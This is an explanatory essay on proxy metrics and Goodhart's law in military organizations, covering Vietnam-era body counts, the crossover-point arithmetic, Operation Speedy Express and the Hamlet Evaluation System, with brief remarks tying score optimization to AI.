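# Proxy metrics in military organizations, from body counts to readiness scores, and what AI optimization does to them

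## What a proxy metric is and how pursuing it can defeat its purpose

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that an organization uses in place of a goal it cannot measure directly. Schools use test scores in place of learning, and police departments use the share of crimes they solve in place of public safety. Armed forces use proxy metrics heavily, and commanders have judged progress by the number of enemy dead, flights flown and targets struck, and by their units' readiness grades. Such a number can be informative for years. Problems tend to start when promotions, budgets or supplies come to depend on it, because people then work to raise the number, and some ways of raising it do nothing for the goal. AI researchers study the same problem, since developers often train AI systems to maximize a score.

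Progress in war is unusually hard to measure directly. A government may send troops abroad to leave a stable allied government behind, for example, but stability depends on what soldiers, officials and rebels will do after the foreign troops leave, which nobody can observe beforehand. The commander still has to decide this month where to send a battalion and report to the capital on how the war is going. So the commander counts something related that can be observed now, perhaps patrols, attacks, or villages with a police post. In a war over territory, a staff can partly track progress on a map, because taking ground is much of what the two sides are fighting about. A staff has far less evidence of progress against guerrillas who hold no front line.

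### Counting actions and counting results

Military staffs distinguish between measures of performance and measures of effectiveness. A measure of performance is a count of what a force did, such as the number of sorties (flights by individual military aircraft). A measure of effectiveness indicates whether those actions changed the situation as intended. According to the handbook of CIMIC-COE, a NATO-accredited center for civil-military cooperation, staffs assess performance by asking whether the force is carrying out its actions as planned, and effectiveness by asking whether it is on track to bring about the intended new situation in the time allowed.

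An air force may be ordered to cut off an enemy army's supplies. Sorties and bombs dropped are measures of performance, while the tonnage of supplies that still reaches the enemy's front is a measure of effectiveness. Tonnage is the better guide but much harder to get. Pilots log their own sorties, but the tonnage has to come from intelligence about roads the enemy tries to hide. Tonnage is also still a proxy. If the political aim is to get the enemy government to agree to a settlement, halving the supplies may not achieve it, because the army may get by on what is left and the leaders may go on refusing.

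US doctrine has gone back and forth on how much to emphasize the distinction. The U.S. Air Force's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Operation Assessment* (2020), a manual the services share, removed the detailed discussion of the two measures on the ground that both are types of indicators. The edition that replaced it, *Operation Assessment* (2026) from ALSSA, the center that writes such shared manuals, has a new appendix on them. The 2020 view has some merit. Calling a number a measure of effectiveness does not make it a better measure of progress toward the political aim, and the newer manual defines assessment by reference to "stated objectives", all of which a force can meet while still failing to achieve what the government went to war for.

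In 1940, the sociologist Robert Merton described how a bureaucracy can lose sight of the difference between a means and its end without anyone deciding to. An organization makes rules so that its officials will act reliably, trains them to follow the rules, and promotes those who do. After a while, the officials see following the rules as the job itself. Merton called this the displacement of goals. Here, goal displacement means that an organization comes to treat a means or a measure as the end it was meant to serve. For example, an officer who has spent ten years in a system that grades units by a certain number may sincerely regard a high number as success.

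Numerical standards do not always have this effect. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an updated version of a 1975 article, the management scholar Steven Kerr (1995) argues that simple, quantifiable standards may succeed in the highly predictable parts of an organization but are likely to cause goal displacement anywhere else. A depot that issues boots is predictable in this sense because if it ships more pairs in the right sizes, more soldiers have boots. A campaign against insurgents is far less predictable. Kerr also argues that managers reward the parts of a job they can see, so the parts they cannot see are neglected.

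### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and four mechanisms

Two social scientists separately stated the problem as a law in the mid-1970s. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a regularity found in past statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His claim is stronger than the warning that correlations may be accidents. Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularities are real but depend on the institutions in place when someone collected the data, and a policy that exploits a regularity can change those institutions.

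Suppose that villages where people give the army many tips about insurgents are safer than others, because people talk when they are not afraid. A headquarters notices the pattern and begins to grade its district officers by the number of tips. The officers start paying for tips and writing down gossip. The number of tips then stops indicating safety, because the pattern held when villagers spoke freely and nobody was graded on the number of tips. Writers today use "Goodhart's law" to mean that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or machines are pushed to raise it.

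Campbell's law comes from a 1976 paper by the psychologist Donald Campbell on evaluating social programs (reprinted as Campbell, 2011), which presents it as two laws. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. These two effects can occur separately. A clerk who falsifies a figure makes it wrong but may leave the work unchanged, while people who change how they work to improve a figure may make the work worse even though the figure is accurate.

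Campbell gives examples of pressure corrupting both an indicator and the process it measures. Some US police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers distorted the rate by leaving complaints unrecorded until they had solved them. They also corrupted justice by arranging lighter sentences for burglars who would confess to other unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglars had probably not committed. A Soviet nail factory made the largest nails when its target was set by weight and the smallest when it was set by number. Campbell admits that the evidence is mostly anecdotal. The most persuasive example comes from Chicago, which guarded its vote counts elaborately and its census hardly at all. People still trusted the census and suspected the votes. Campbell thinks they were right, since jobs and power had always depended on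 the votes, and until recently nobody had used the census to decide anything political. This fits the claim that indicators get corrupted because they are used to make decisions, rather than because they are poorly safeguarded, though votes and censuses differ in many other ways.

Neither law specifies how the measure and the goal diverge. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms. They imagine a regulator, here a headquarters, with a true goal G that it cannot observe and a metric M that it can. The headquarters favors whatever scores above some threshold on M, and a higher threshold means stronger selection. Optimization means searching possible actions for those that raise a given score most. Stronger optimization searches more widely, so it is more likely to find actions that score well but do little for the goal, which is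 why Manheim and Garrabrant consider the problem especially critical for AI.

**Regressional.** Here the metric is simply the goal plus random error:

M = G + noise

Anything that scores very high on a metric probably does fairly well on the underlying goal, but it was probably also lucky. Suppose a headquarters scores a hundred battalions and singles out the top five as models for the rest. Assume that true quality and measurement error both follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the errors average zero. The best estimate for a battalion that scores 20 points above average is then that it is 10 points better than average and that the other 10 points are noise. The headquarters will be disappointed by next year's scores, even though nobody cheated and the metric had no bias. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the most basic of the four variants of Goodhart's law, because it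 affects every inexact metric.

An **extremal** failure can occur when a relationship that held over the ordinary range is pushed far outside it. The headquarters may have had a simplified picture that was good enough for the cases it had seen, or the world may work differently at the extreme. The instrument may also behave differently, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. In another invented military example, an artillery staff finds that the enemy attacks less on days when the staff's guns fire more shells, so it triples the rate of fire. By the second week, the guns have hit every position the staff knows about and are firing into empty woods. The shell count keeps rising without any further drop in attacks.

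In the **causal** case, the headquarters' own intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. The crudest form is to set the metric directly. Suppose that in safe towns the market stays open until evening, so a staff officer can judge a town's safety by its market hours. If the army then orders shopkeepers everywhere to stay open until evening, the towns are no safer and the staff has lost a useful sign. A headquarters could do this even if it correctly understood how market hours and safety were related before the order.

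In the **adversarial** case, other people have goals of their own and know what headquarters is measuring. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law here, along with the "cobra effect", named after a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Campbell himself gave a military example. Once American commanders in Vietnam graded units by their body count, the reported number of enemy killed, the units had, in his words, "a new military goal, that of having bodies to count".

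The four often occur together, and in a real case it can be hard to say how much each contributed. Distinguishing them is still useful because a remedy for one may not help with another. More careful counting, for example, reduces regressional error but doesn't stop a battalion from looking for things to count. Campbell notes a common belief that using several imperfect indicators at once will ease the problem, but adds that V. F. Ridgway, who had studied performance measures two decades earlier, doubted it.

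### A leadership, a force and a choice of metric

Most of these examples seem to involve a careless choice of metric, but a leadership that thinks carefully can also choose one that makes its force behave badly. *Performance measurement in military operations* (Blanken and Lepore, 2015) shows this with a formal model. In the model, a political leadership picks one of several imperfect metrics, and a military force then takes its score into account when deciding how to act. The leadership wants the metric to give the force a reason to take the right action, and it also wants to learn from the score about the war it is in. The model's main point is that one metric may serve the first purpose well and a different metric the second.

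In Blanken and Lepore's two-state example, the enemy is either weak or strong, and the force can attack directly or indirectly. Against a weak enemy, a direct attack is worth 20 to the leadership and an indirect attack 0. Against a strong enemy, a direct attack is worth 2 and an indirect attack 5. So the right action is to attack a weak enemy directly and a strong one indirectly. The force knows which enemy it faces, but the leadership sees only the score. The table adds scores for two metrics. The values to the leadership are Blanken and Lepore's, while the scores are illustrative, and any others in the same order would work as well.

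| Enemy | Attack | Value to the leadership | Score on the steering metric | Score on the revealing metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Direct | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Weak | Indirect | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Strong | Direct | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Strong | Indirect | 5 | 10 | 3 |

Under the steering metric, a force that cares only about its score attacks a weak enemy directly and a strong enemy indirectly, scoring 10 in both cases. Both choices are right, but because the leadership sees a 10 either way, it can't learn from the score whether the enemy is weak or strong.

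Under the revealing metric, the same force makes the wrong choice against both weak and strong enemies. It attacks a weak enemy indirectly, because that scores 6 rather than 4, and a strong enemy directly, because that scores 9 rather than 3. But the leadership can now tell from the score whether the enemy is weak or strong, since a 6 can only mean a weak enemy and a 9 can only mean a strong one.

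If the two kinds of enemy are equally likely, the leadership gets 12.5 on average from the steering metric and 1 from the revealing metric, so the steering metric is better if only the attack matters. But the leadership also has to decide whether to send more troops, open negotiations or go home, and those decisions depend on how strong the enemy is. If knowing the enemy's strength is worth more than 11.5 to the leadership, the revealing metric is the better choice, even though the leadership knows the force will then attack the wrong way every time.

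Nobody in this example lies, and every score is accurate. The conflict arises because the leadership has only imperfect metrics to choose from, as is normal for a government trying to follow a war from its capital. If it could score the force by the true values in the table, the conflict would disappear. The force would choose correctly, and the leadership could tell from a score of 20 or 5 which enemy the force had faced.

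The choice of metric matters more when the force doesn't share the leadership's goal. A force that does share it will attack correctly under any metric, so the leadership can pick the one from which it learns most. The model draws here on Kerr's 1975 comparison of the incentives of American soldiers in two wars. Kerr assumes that soldiers in both wars wanted above all to get home alive. In the Second World War, soldiers went home when the war was won, so they had a reason to help win it. In Vietnam, they went home at the end of a fixed tour, whether or not the war was won. Kerr adds that a soldier who refused orders in Vietnam was much more likely to get a period of rest than a punishment, so the army was rewarding disobedience even though it wanted soldiers to obey.

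Kerr concedes that this oversimplifies. The argument is also incomplete, because one soldier's obedience hardly changes the date of victory. A purely selfish soldier in 1944 therefore also had reason to hang back and let others take the hill. Loyalty to comrades, fear of punishment and belief in the cause must have produced some of the obedience that Kerr attributes to the rule about going home. The contrast that Blanken and Lepore need still holds. A force's interests may be close to its leadership's in one war and far from them in another, and the leadership may not know which kind of war it is in.

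A leadership will be too optimistic if it thinks its force may share its goal when the force in fact cares only about the score. Before the fighting starts, it expects too much because its forecast gives some weight to the possibility that the force will act correctly regardless of the metric. It then misreads the results. If the force shared its goal, a good score would be good news because it would reflect the situation. But when a force cares only about the score, a good score is partly or wholly the result of chasing it. The leadership cannot tell which kind of force produced the score, so it settles on an interpretation between the two, which is too favorable.

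A third illustrative metric shows the size of the error. It scores a direct attack 10 against either enemy and an indirect attack 3, roughly as a casualty count would. The score-chasing force always attacks directly and reports a 10. The leadership thinks it equally likely that the enemy is weak or strong, and equally likely that the force shares its goal or does not. A force that shared the goal would report a 10 only against a weak enemy, so the leadership rules out the case in which such a force faces a strong one. The enemy is weak in two of the three remaining cases, so the leadership now puts the chance of a weak enemy at two in three and values the direct attack at 14. Had it known that the force was chasing the score, it would have kept the chance at one in two and the value at 11. Further 10s will not correct the mistake if the enemy and the force stay the same, because the force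 would report a 10 in all three remaining cases.

The example assumes that the leadership wants to know how the war is going. Larsen argues in *Substitute for Victory*, a thesis on performance measurement in war, that metrics have often served other purposes too. In Larsen's account, politicians have used them to show the press and the public that a war was succeeding, and military commands have used them both to improve operations and to keep politicians from interfering. Politicians and commands with those motives can have good reason to keep a metric they no longer believe in.

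## Body counts in Vietnam

The United States sent combat troops to South Vietnam in 1965 to stop a communist insurgency from taking over the country. North Vietnam backed the insurgents, known as the Viet Cong, and sent its own army units south to fight beside them. The American political objective was a stable, independent, non-communist South Vietnam. The Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the headquarters that ran the American war, could not measure that directly, so it tracked many other things, including the number of enemy soldiers killed, which became notorious.

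Officers who had fought in Europe had not faced this problem. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis 2009), a history of how the army tried to measure its progress in Vietnam, compares the war with the Normandy campaign of 1944. Commanders in Normandy could track the number of divisions ashore, the ground they held and the Germans killed or captured, and all of these rose as the Allies came closer to winning. In South Vietnam, a battalion could clear a valley, leave, and find the enemy back a week later. General William Westmoreland, who commanded MACV from 1964 to 1968, conceded in his memoir that statistics were an imperfect gauge of progress but asked, in a war without front lines, "how else to measure it?" (quoted in Daddis 2019, *Planning for a War in Paradise*).

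In a 1995 article, *Body Counts and "Success" in the Vietnam and Korean Wars*, Scott Gartner and Marissa Myers found that the US Army had also turned to counting enemy casualties in Korea, once the front had settled into a stalemate and territory no longer showed who was winning. If so, the practice owed more to the kind of war than to particular officials. Many accounts blame Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, who had made a name in statistical analysis during the Second World War. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the Vietnam War, allows that McNamara may have increased the reliance on statistics, but notes that military briefings remained heavily statistical long after he left.

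In the early 1960s, officials paid most attention to the ratios of personnel lost and weapons captured between the South Vietnamese government's forces and the Viet Cong. The weapons ratio was more reliable because soldiers could hand in captured rifles for someone else to count. Other metrics measured only effort. In 1964, American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrol by how many fishing boats it searched each month. According to a Vietnamese officer who commanded the force, the patrols then concentrated on crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, and neglected waters where they were more likely to find Viet Cong.

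### The crossover point

In February 1966, President Lyndon Johnson met Westmoreland and South Vietnam's leaders in Honolulu, where American officials gave Westmoreland six goals for the year. One was to reduce the communist forces, by the end of the year, at least as fast as they could bring in new soldiers. The point at which an enemy loses soldiers faster than it can replace them became known as the crossover point. For any month, MACV would be past it if

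K + W + C > S + N

The enemy's losses are on the left. K is the number killed in battle, W is the number who later die of wounds or never fight again, and C is the number who surrender or desert. The replacements are on the right, where S is the number of recruits from South Vietnam and N is the number of soldiers who come down from the North. Enemy strength falls by the difference between the two sides.

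MACV counted enemy dead mainly from the body count and did not measure enemy losses from wounds. According to *The War in Numbers*, it assumed 28 such losses for every 100 known dead, and 35 by 1967. At the later rate, a report of 1,000 bodies became 1,350 losses, and an officer who invented 100 bodies added 135 losses to the estimate.

The inequality made the body count the basis of a theory of victory. If losses stayed ahead of replacements, the communist force would shrink until its leaders saw that they could not win and gave up. Westmoreland said in 1967 that the United States would go on "bleeding them" until North Vietnam's leaders in Hanoi had to reassess their position. Under this theory, a higher body count was a sign that the war was going well, and the killing itself was also supposed to bring about victory. Ukraine has more recently set a casualty target based on similar reasoning.

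Hanoi controlled much of the inequality. It set N by deciding how many soldiers to send south. It influenced S, because the Viet Cong recruited in villages they controlled, and it had a large say in K. *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017) argues that the US military vastly underestimated how far the enemy could limit its losses by choosing when not to fight. Suppose the communists lose 9,000 men a month and replace 9,500. If more American battalions raise the losses to 10,000, MACV is past the crossover point. Hanoi can then send another 1,000 men a month, or order its units to avoid battle until losses fall.

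*Crossover Points* reports that when Westmoreland requested more troops in April 1967, President Johnson asked whether the enemy couldn't also add divisions, and "If so, where does it all end?"

Official estimates from 1966 show how far enemy losses were from matching replacements. *NIE 14.3 66*, a US intelligence estimate, judged that the Viet Cong could recruit and train 7,000 to 10,000 men a month and that 55,000 to 75,000 would come from the North that year, a total of 139,000 to 195,000 replacements a year. That October, *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* put enemy deaths in and after battle at more than 60,000 a year. For losses to match even the low estimate of replacements, about 79,000 men a year would have had to surrender, desert or suffer disabling wounds. McNamara called the large number of enemy killed the "one thing demonstrably going for us",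 but reported that the enemy could apparently more than replace its losses. He also wrote that there was no sign that enemy morale was about to break, and that the effort to bring the countryside under government control had "if anything gone backward".

### When officials said they had reached it

Accounts differ on when the United States reached the crossover point, partly because officials applied the test to different parts of the enemy force. In the 1966 intelligence estimate, analysts wrote that by the end of 1967 losses might exceed what the Viet Cong could replace from within South Vietnam. This comparison leaves out N, and the analysts noted that Hanoi might respond by sending more men. On April 24, 1967, Robert Komer, a White House adviser soon to take over pacification (the effort to secure and win over the countryside), doubted that the Viet Cong could replace their losses but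 assumed that the North Vietnamese army could.

Three days later, Westmoreland told Johnson that the crossover point appeared to have come the month before, except in the two northernmost provinces. Major General William DePuy (1967), then at the Pentagon, wrote in *Memorandum From the Special Assistant for Counterinsurgency and Special Activities (DePuy)* that American marines had left pacification work to meet reinforced North Vietnamese units in those same two provinces. Westmoreland's claim therefore excluded the part of the country where Hanoi was adding troops. *Crossover Points*, which describes Westmoreland's meeting with Johnson, concludes that the crossover point remained as elusive as ever.

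A falling total for enemy strength would have supported Westmoreland's claim, but the staff was also under pressure to keep the strength figures low. According to *The War in Numbers*, MACV's intelligence chief was ready by May 1967 to correct estimates that the staff knew were too low. The corrections would have roughly doubled the figure for the communists' political organization and raised those for guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland blocked the change because he was worried about the reaction of the press, Congress and the president. That summer, even the lowest figures analysts could defend implied a total well above 400,000, while the press had an official total of 297,000. The new intelligence chief, Brigadier General Phillip Davidson, told the staff that headquarters would not accept a number higher than the one the press already had.

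MACV's solution was to change which groups it counted in its total for enemy strength. Its September summary gave a total of 295,840. In October it removed the militias and the political organization, and the total fell to 235,852 even though the figures for guerrillas and support troops had risen. Anyone who compared the two totals without reading the definitions would have thought the enemy had lost about 60,000 people in a month.

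In late 1967, the Johnson administration brought Westmoreland home to reassure the public, according to *reporters question general westmoreland*, a page on DocsTeach, the US National Archives' teaching site. He told journalists that the war had reached a point "when the end begins to come into view". At the end of January 1968, the communists launched the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam. MACV estimated that North Vietnamese units in the South had 55,744 troops on the day the offensive began. By July, it had revised that figure to 93,501. *The War in Numbers* suggests that officials might have taken warnings of an offensive more seriously if MACV had admitted how fast the enemy was growing.

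### How much loss Hanoi would accept

Even a genuine crossover would not have ended the war unless the leaders in Hanoi had a breaking point. Mueller (1980), in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, argues that American officials had good historical reasons to expect one. Mueller estimates communist battle deaths at 500,000 to 600,000, or 2.5 to 3 percent of a prewar population of 20 million. That population includes the southerners Mueller counts as loyal to the North. Hardly any of the hundreds of participants in a data set of 100 international wars since 1816 lost as much as 2 percent, and most of those that did were industrial nations fighting for survival in the two world wars. Japan lost about 1.4 percent in the Second World War before it surrendered. North Vietnam could have stopped at any time and kept its own state, since Washington wanted it only to leave the South alone.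 Mueller concludes that the American strategy was a reasonable mistake.

The percentage depends on which population is counted. It falls to between 1.7 and 2 percent of all 30 million Vietnamese, north and south, and rises to between 3 and 4 percent of the North's 16 million alone. According to one of Mueller's footnotes, North Korea, another communist state that tried to reunite a divided country by force, may have lost about 6 percent of its people in battle. Mueller argues that North Korea had lost its war long before its losses rose that high, and that only China's intervention saved it. But North Korea resembles North Vietnam more closely than most countries in the data set do, so an official who had started from that case in 1965 would have had less reason for confidence.

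Mueller doubts that killing more soldiers could have made Hanoi give up. Defense Department analysts found it physically impossible for the North to run short of men of fighting age, though some American officers thought it might. In interviews, prisoners expressed a confidence in victory that astonished the researcher who studied them. The North's commander, General Vo Nguyen Giap, accepted in a 1969 interview that half a million of its soldiers had died, and said the war would go on for 50 years if necessary. Dean Rusk, who had been Johnson's secretary of state, admitted in 1971 that he had underestimated North Vietnamese determination. The war eventually lost public support in the United States, and Mueller calls the outcome a triumph for Hanoi's own strategy of attrition, though one that took many lives.

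### From the battlefield to Washington

A body count usually began with a company or platoon that had just been in a fight. Soldiers looked over the ground if they could, and their officers sent a number up by radio through battalion, brigade and division. MACV in Saigon totaled the reports, added its allowance for the wounded and passed the results to Washington and the press. Superiors judged officers by the counts those officers reported. According to *The War in Numbers*, MACV put heavy pressure on unit commanders to report high counts, and a low count hurt an officer's chances of promotion.

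Short tours made the pressure worse. Askonas notes that officers generally held a field command for six or twelve months. Getting a district to trust its government takes far longer, so a battalion commander who was doing it well might have little to show by the end of his tour. The body count was the only metric he could reliably raise before his next evaluation.

The count could be wrong even when no one made up a number. Two platoons might report the same bodies, or a company might count villagers who had died in the crossfire. But officers also invented figures. H. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led US forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, said that he and other officers "all knew that we had lied about body count". Superiors would radio after a battle to ask for the figure. If Schwarzkopf didn't know it, they would tell him to make one up, and eventually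 he would say 250 to get rid of them.

In September 1974, Douglas Kinnard, a former officer in the war, sent a questionnaire to the 173 army generals who had held command positions in Vietnam. Two-thirds of them replied, or roughly 115. Kinnard asked whether the body count was one of the following:

| Answer offered | Share of generals |
|---|---|
| "within reason accurate" | 26% |
| Underestimated, even with MACV's addition for later deaths | 3% |
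| "often inflated" | 61% |
| Other, or no answer | 10% |

About 70 generals said units had often inflated the count. Some added comments such as "often blatant lies" and "a fake – totally worthless". Mueller points out that the answers overlap, because a general could believe the count was often inflated and still accurate within reason. It is also unclear from the word "often" how large the exaggeration was. But the survey is strong evidence that false reporting was widespread and that senior officers knew about it, because these generals had run the system themselves and had little reason to make it look worse than it was.

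### How far off the totals were

The total American body count may have been roughly accurate even though many individual reports were false. Askonas argues that the estimates were probably off by no more than 15 to 20 percent, because the largest share of the count came from artillery and bombing, and staffs assessed those results more cautiously than infantry units assessed their own. *The War in Numbers* also argues that the total may not have been exaggerated, because deaths that were never counted may have offset the invented ones. Troops could seldom inspect the places they had shelled or bombed, so it argues that a great many deaths there went unrecorded. The count also missed soldiers who died of disease or whose comrades carried their bodies away.

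The two accounts disagree about how well the Americans counted the victims of bombing and shelling, so they do not really confirm each other. Good checks were also rare at the time. One study compared the 1966 body count with 70 captured enemy documents and confirmed it to within 1.8 percent. The Defense Department's Systems Analysis Office reviewed the same documents and concluded that the count was at least 30 percent too high.

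Estimates of the death toll for the whole war differ even more. The Defense Department put communist military deaths at 950,765 for 1965 to 1974. The historian Guenter Lewy subtracted 30 percent for exaggeration and then a third of the remainder as civilians, which gave 444,000. Mueller objects that the 30 percent already seems to allow for civilians, and prefers 500,000 to 600,000. But Vietnam's government has since reported 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing. *The War in Numbers* treats these figures as rough estimates because they are rounded to the nearest 100,000, but finds them broadly compatible with the American claim of 851,000 killed by 1972. The later evidence makes Askonas's view more plausible than it would have seemed in 1980, though it cannot settle the matter.

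An error of 15 to 20 percent would still have been too large for the crossover test. If MACV reported 10,000 enemy losses in a month, but the true figure was 15 percent lower, the enemy lost 8,500 men. If the enemy also gained 9,000 replacements that month, MACV would believe it had shrunk by 1,000 men when it had grown by 500. The test depended on a fairly small difference between two large numbers, and the Americans found replacements at least as hard to estimate as deaths. Even if the total for the whole war was accurate, the monthly figures and the comparisons between units that affected promotions could still be unreliable.

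Body counts could fail in three ways. A battalion that reports 50 enemy dead may have killed only 20, an error that an independent check could correct. Or it may have killed 50, but Hanoi sends 50 more men. The report is then accurate, but the killing has not brought victory any closer, and only a different strategy would help. Or the battalion may have killed 50 by leaving the villages it was guarding to look for a fight in the jungle. The report is again accurate, but the battalion has made the villagers less safe in order to have something to report. To prevent this, headquarters would have had to stop rewarding the count or reward guarding villages just as much.

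### Whether attrition was the only measure

Several historians argue that the usual story overstates how much the body count mattered at headquarters. Askonas, drawing on Daddis's work, says that MACV collected more than 180 metrics, including a computerized score for hamlets, but had no strategy definite enough to show which mattered most. Daddis points out that attrition was only one of the six Honolulu goals. Westmoreland was also supposed to raise the share of the population living in secure areas from 50 to 60 percent, raise the share of critical roads and railroads open for use from 20 to 50 percent, destroy more of the enemy's bases, defend towns and food-producing areas, and pacify areas with another 235,000 people. In Daddis's view, these goals supported a comprehensive strategy that Westmoreland had already set out in 1965.

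In a 2022 article for HistoryNet, the historian Erik Villard similarly argues that attrition dominated Westmoreland's strategy out of necessity but never excluded other methods. The communists' large full-time units could have overwhelmed the South Vietnamese army, so someone had to contain them before the government could root out insurgents in the villages.

Other writers give attrition a larger role. Frohnhoefer (2013), in *General Creighton Abrams and the Operational Approach of Attrition*, argues that attrition remained the real strategy even under Abrams, who replaced Westmoreland in 1968 and promoted a "one-war" approach meant to protect the population. Escobar (2016), in *A Strategy of Attrition*, argues that the offensives of 1967 failed because they made the countryside less secure and alienated its people. Escobar also argues that even with half a million soldiers, Westmoreland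 had too few to attack the large units and protect the villages at the same time.

Operation Attleboro, which Daddis describes, shows what this choice could lead to. In late 1966, American troops went looking for a Viet Cong division near the Cambodian border. By the end, 18 American and three South Vietnamese battalions had joined the operation, and aircraft had dropped 12,000 tons of bombs and other munitions. On one day, American artillery fired more than 14,000 rounds. DePuy, who commanded the 1st Infantry Division in the operation, was extremely satisfied with the results. Daddis considers the gains short-lived and adds that the Americans, focused on finding large units, overlooked how much of the Viet Cong's power came from their political organization in the villages.

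Five months later, DePuy's report from the Pentagon was less reassuring. Pacification had advanced most where American and allied troops kept attacking the middle tier of the enemy's forces, the battalions and companies that stayed within one province and supported the local guerrillas. Where those troops had left to fight the largest units in remote areas and along the borders, pacification had suffered a "marked adverse impact". DePuy also noted that MACV's reporting system did not distinguish between operations against the two kinds of force. A dead enemy soldier therefore counted the same whether he came from a division on the Cambodian border or from a company that threatened a village every night.

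DePuy reported that South Vietnamese forces could not by themselves deal with even the provincial units, which partly supports Villard. But his report also means that killing more of the enemy could set pacification back if they were killed elsewhere.

This suggests that each group of historians may be right about a different level of the army. Westmoreland could have 180 metrics and a balanced plan in Saigon while a battalion commander with six months to make an impression cared mostly about the body count. Askonas argues that the count did more damage in the field than at headquarters, because the incentives pushed field officers to pursue the enemy aggressively at the expense of the political mission. The force in Blanken and Lepore's model behaves similarly, attacking directly whenever a casualty count rewards it.

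### The 9th Infantry Division in the Mekong Delta

The 9th Infantry Division fought in the Mekong Delta, a flat, densely populated rice-growing region south of Saigon. Major General Julian Ewell, one of the body count's firmest defenders, took command in early 1968. Ewell and Ira Hunt, the division's chief of staff, later described their methods in *Sharpening the Combat Edge*, which the army published in 1974. The book is about using operations analysis, the quantitative study of military activity, to support a commander's judgment.

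Some of this work would have helped almost any division, and it didn't require anyone to shoot at a doubtful target. Ewell and Hunt found that their rifle companies were fielding far fewer men than they had on their rolls, and set out to raise the number. They studied how long soldiers could stand in flooded paddies before skin disease disabled them, and limited operations to about two days, followed by time to dry out. They also improved helicopter maintenance so that more aircraft could fly.

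The division also analyzed which tactics produced the most contact with the enemy and the most enemy losses. It compared results with and without helicopter support, expanded its night operations, and tracked the ratio of enemy dead to American dead. In terms of Goodhart's law, the division was strongly optimizing a proxy. The ratio rose when the division killed an armed guerrilla or kept one of its own men alive, but it also rose when soldiers killed a farmer and reported him as a guerrilla, and civilian deaths did not lower it.

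Operation Speedy Express ran from December 1968 to May 1969. According to Askonas, the division reported 10,899 enemy dead and 2,579 captured but recovered only 748 weapons, one for every 14 or 15 bodies. Published figures for American deaths range from about 240 to 267, so the division claimed to have killed at least 40 enemy soldiers for each man it lost. Officials had trusted counts of captured weapons more than counts of enemy losses since the early 1960s, and in this operation the weapons count suggested much less success than the body count. Askonas writes that pacification officials were furious because the operation's heavy-handedness undid years of their work.

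The division wrote in its official report on the operation that it recovered few weapons because it had killed much of the enemy at night or from the air, when troops could not easily search for them, and because many guerrillas did not carry any. Both reasons are plausible, and the Viet Cong did use unarmed porters and other helpers. But a helicopter crew that could not land to pick up a rifle at night would also have had trouble telling who the dead were, so the division's explanation is also a reason to distrust its high body count. Ewell defended the wider approach too, and maintained that only force against the Viet Cong could break their hold on the delta.

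*Newsweek* published an investigation of the operation in 1972. In a confidential report that followed, the army's inspector general found no way to determine a precise number of civilian casualties but judged that they had been substantial and that there was a fairly solid case for 5,000 to 7,000. That range equals 46 to 64 percent of the reported enemy dead, though the body count may not have included all of these civilians. The journalist Nick Turse brought the estimate to wide public attention in 2008.

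The high count did not hurt Ewell's career. Abrams promoted Ewell and gave him a larger command.

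## Computer-scored hamlets in Vietnam

The United States also tried to measure something much closer to its political objective than enemy deaths. In January 1967, at McNamara's request, American officials in Saigon started the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), which graded each hamlet in South Vietnam by how far the government had pacified it. A hamlet is a small settlement, and several usually make up a village. The grades ran from A, for completely pacified, to E, with a separate category for hamlets under Viet Cong control.

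Once a month, the senior American adviser in each of about 220 districts gave every hamlet in the district a letter grade on 18 indicators, including enemy attacks, local defense, schools and public works. Staff at province headquarters reviewed the worksheets and sent them to Saigon for entry into a computer. A later version of the system covered more than 12,000 hamlets.

### How well the advisers graded

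The army hired a research company, Simulmatics, to test how far it could trust the grades. According to *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968), the company's teams began questioning advisers in 40 districts in August 1967. They also sent Saigon University students to 106 hamlets to interview 543 residents and 66 local officials. The students could not safely enter hamlets graded E or under Viet Cong control, so the test left out the places that advisers probably knew least about.

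More than half of the advisers had no training in Vietnamese. Most had at least 40 hamlets to grade, and a third of them visited fewer than 60 percent of their hamlets in a month. In 70 percent of the districts, advisers said that their only information besides their own observation came from Vietnamese sources. For health care, the worksheet mentioned only visits by medical teams, so some advisers gave an E to hamlets a short ride from a good government clinic. The full guidelines allowed a higher grade, but those advisers had not read them closely.

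Pool and colleagues compared the advisers' grades with ratings based on the interviews. On security, the grades had a correlation of 0.53 with both the hamlet chiefs' views and the researchers' own ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. On development, which included schools and welfare, the correlation was 0.30 with the chiefs' views and 0.14 with the researchers' ratings. The overall correlation with residents' views was only 0.07, although residents could speak to fewer than half of the topics.

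The researchers concluded that the system was basically sound for following national and district trends, especially in security. They pointed out that in 20 of 28 districts the adviser's average was within one letter grade of their own. But that is a lenient test on a five-letter scale. When they compared advisers' ratings with residents', 68.9 percent of hamlets passed it, compared with 66.8 percent expected by chance.

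In seven of the other eight districts, the adviser was the more optimistic one. None of the seven had a civilian adviser on the team, and in six the senior adviser knew no Vietnamese. These are small numbers, and the researchers acknowledged that an optimistic adviser might sometimes know more than they did.

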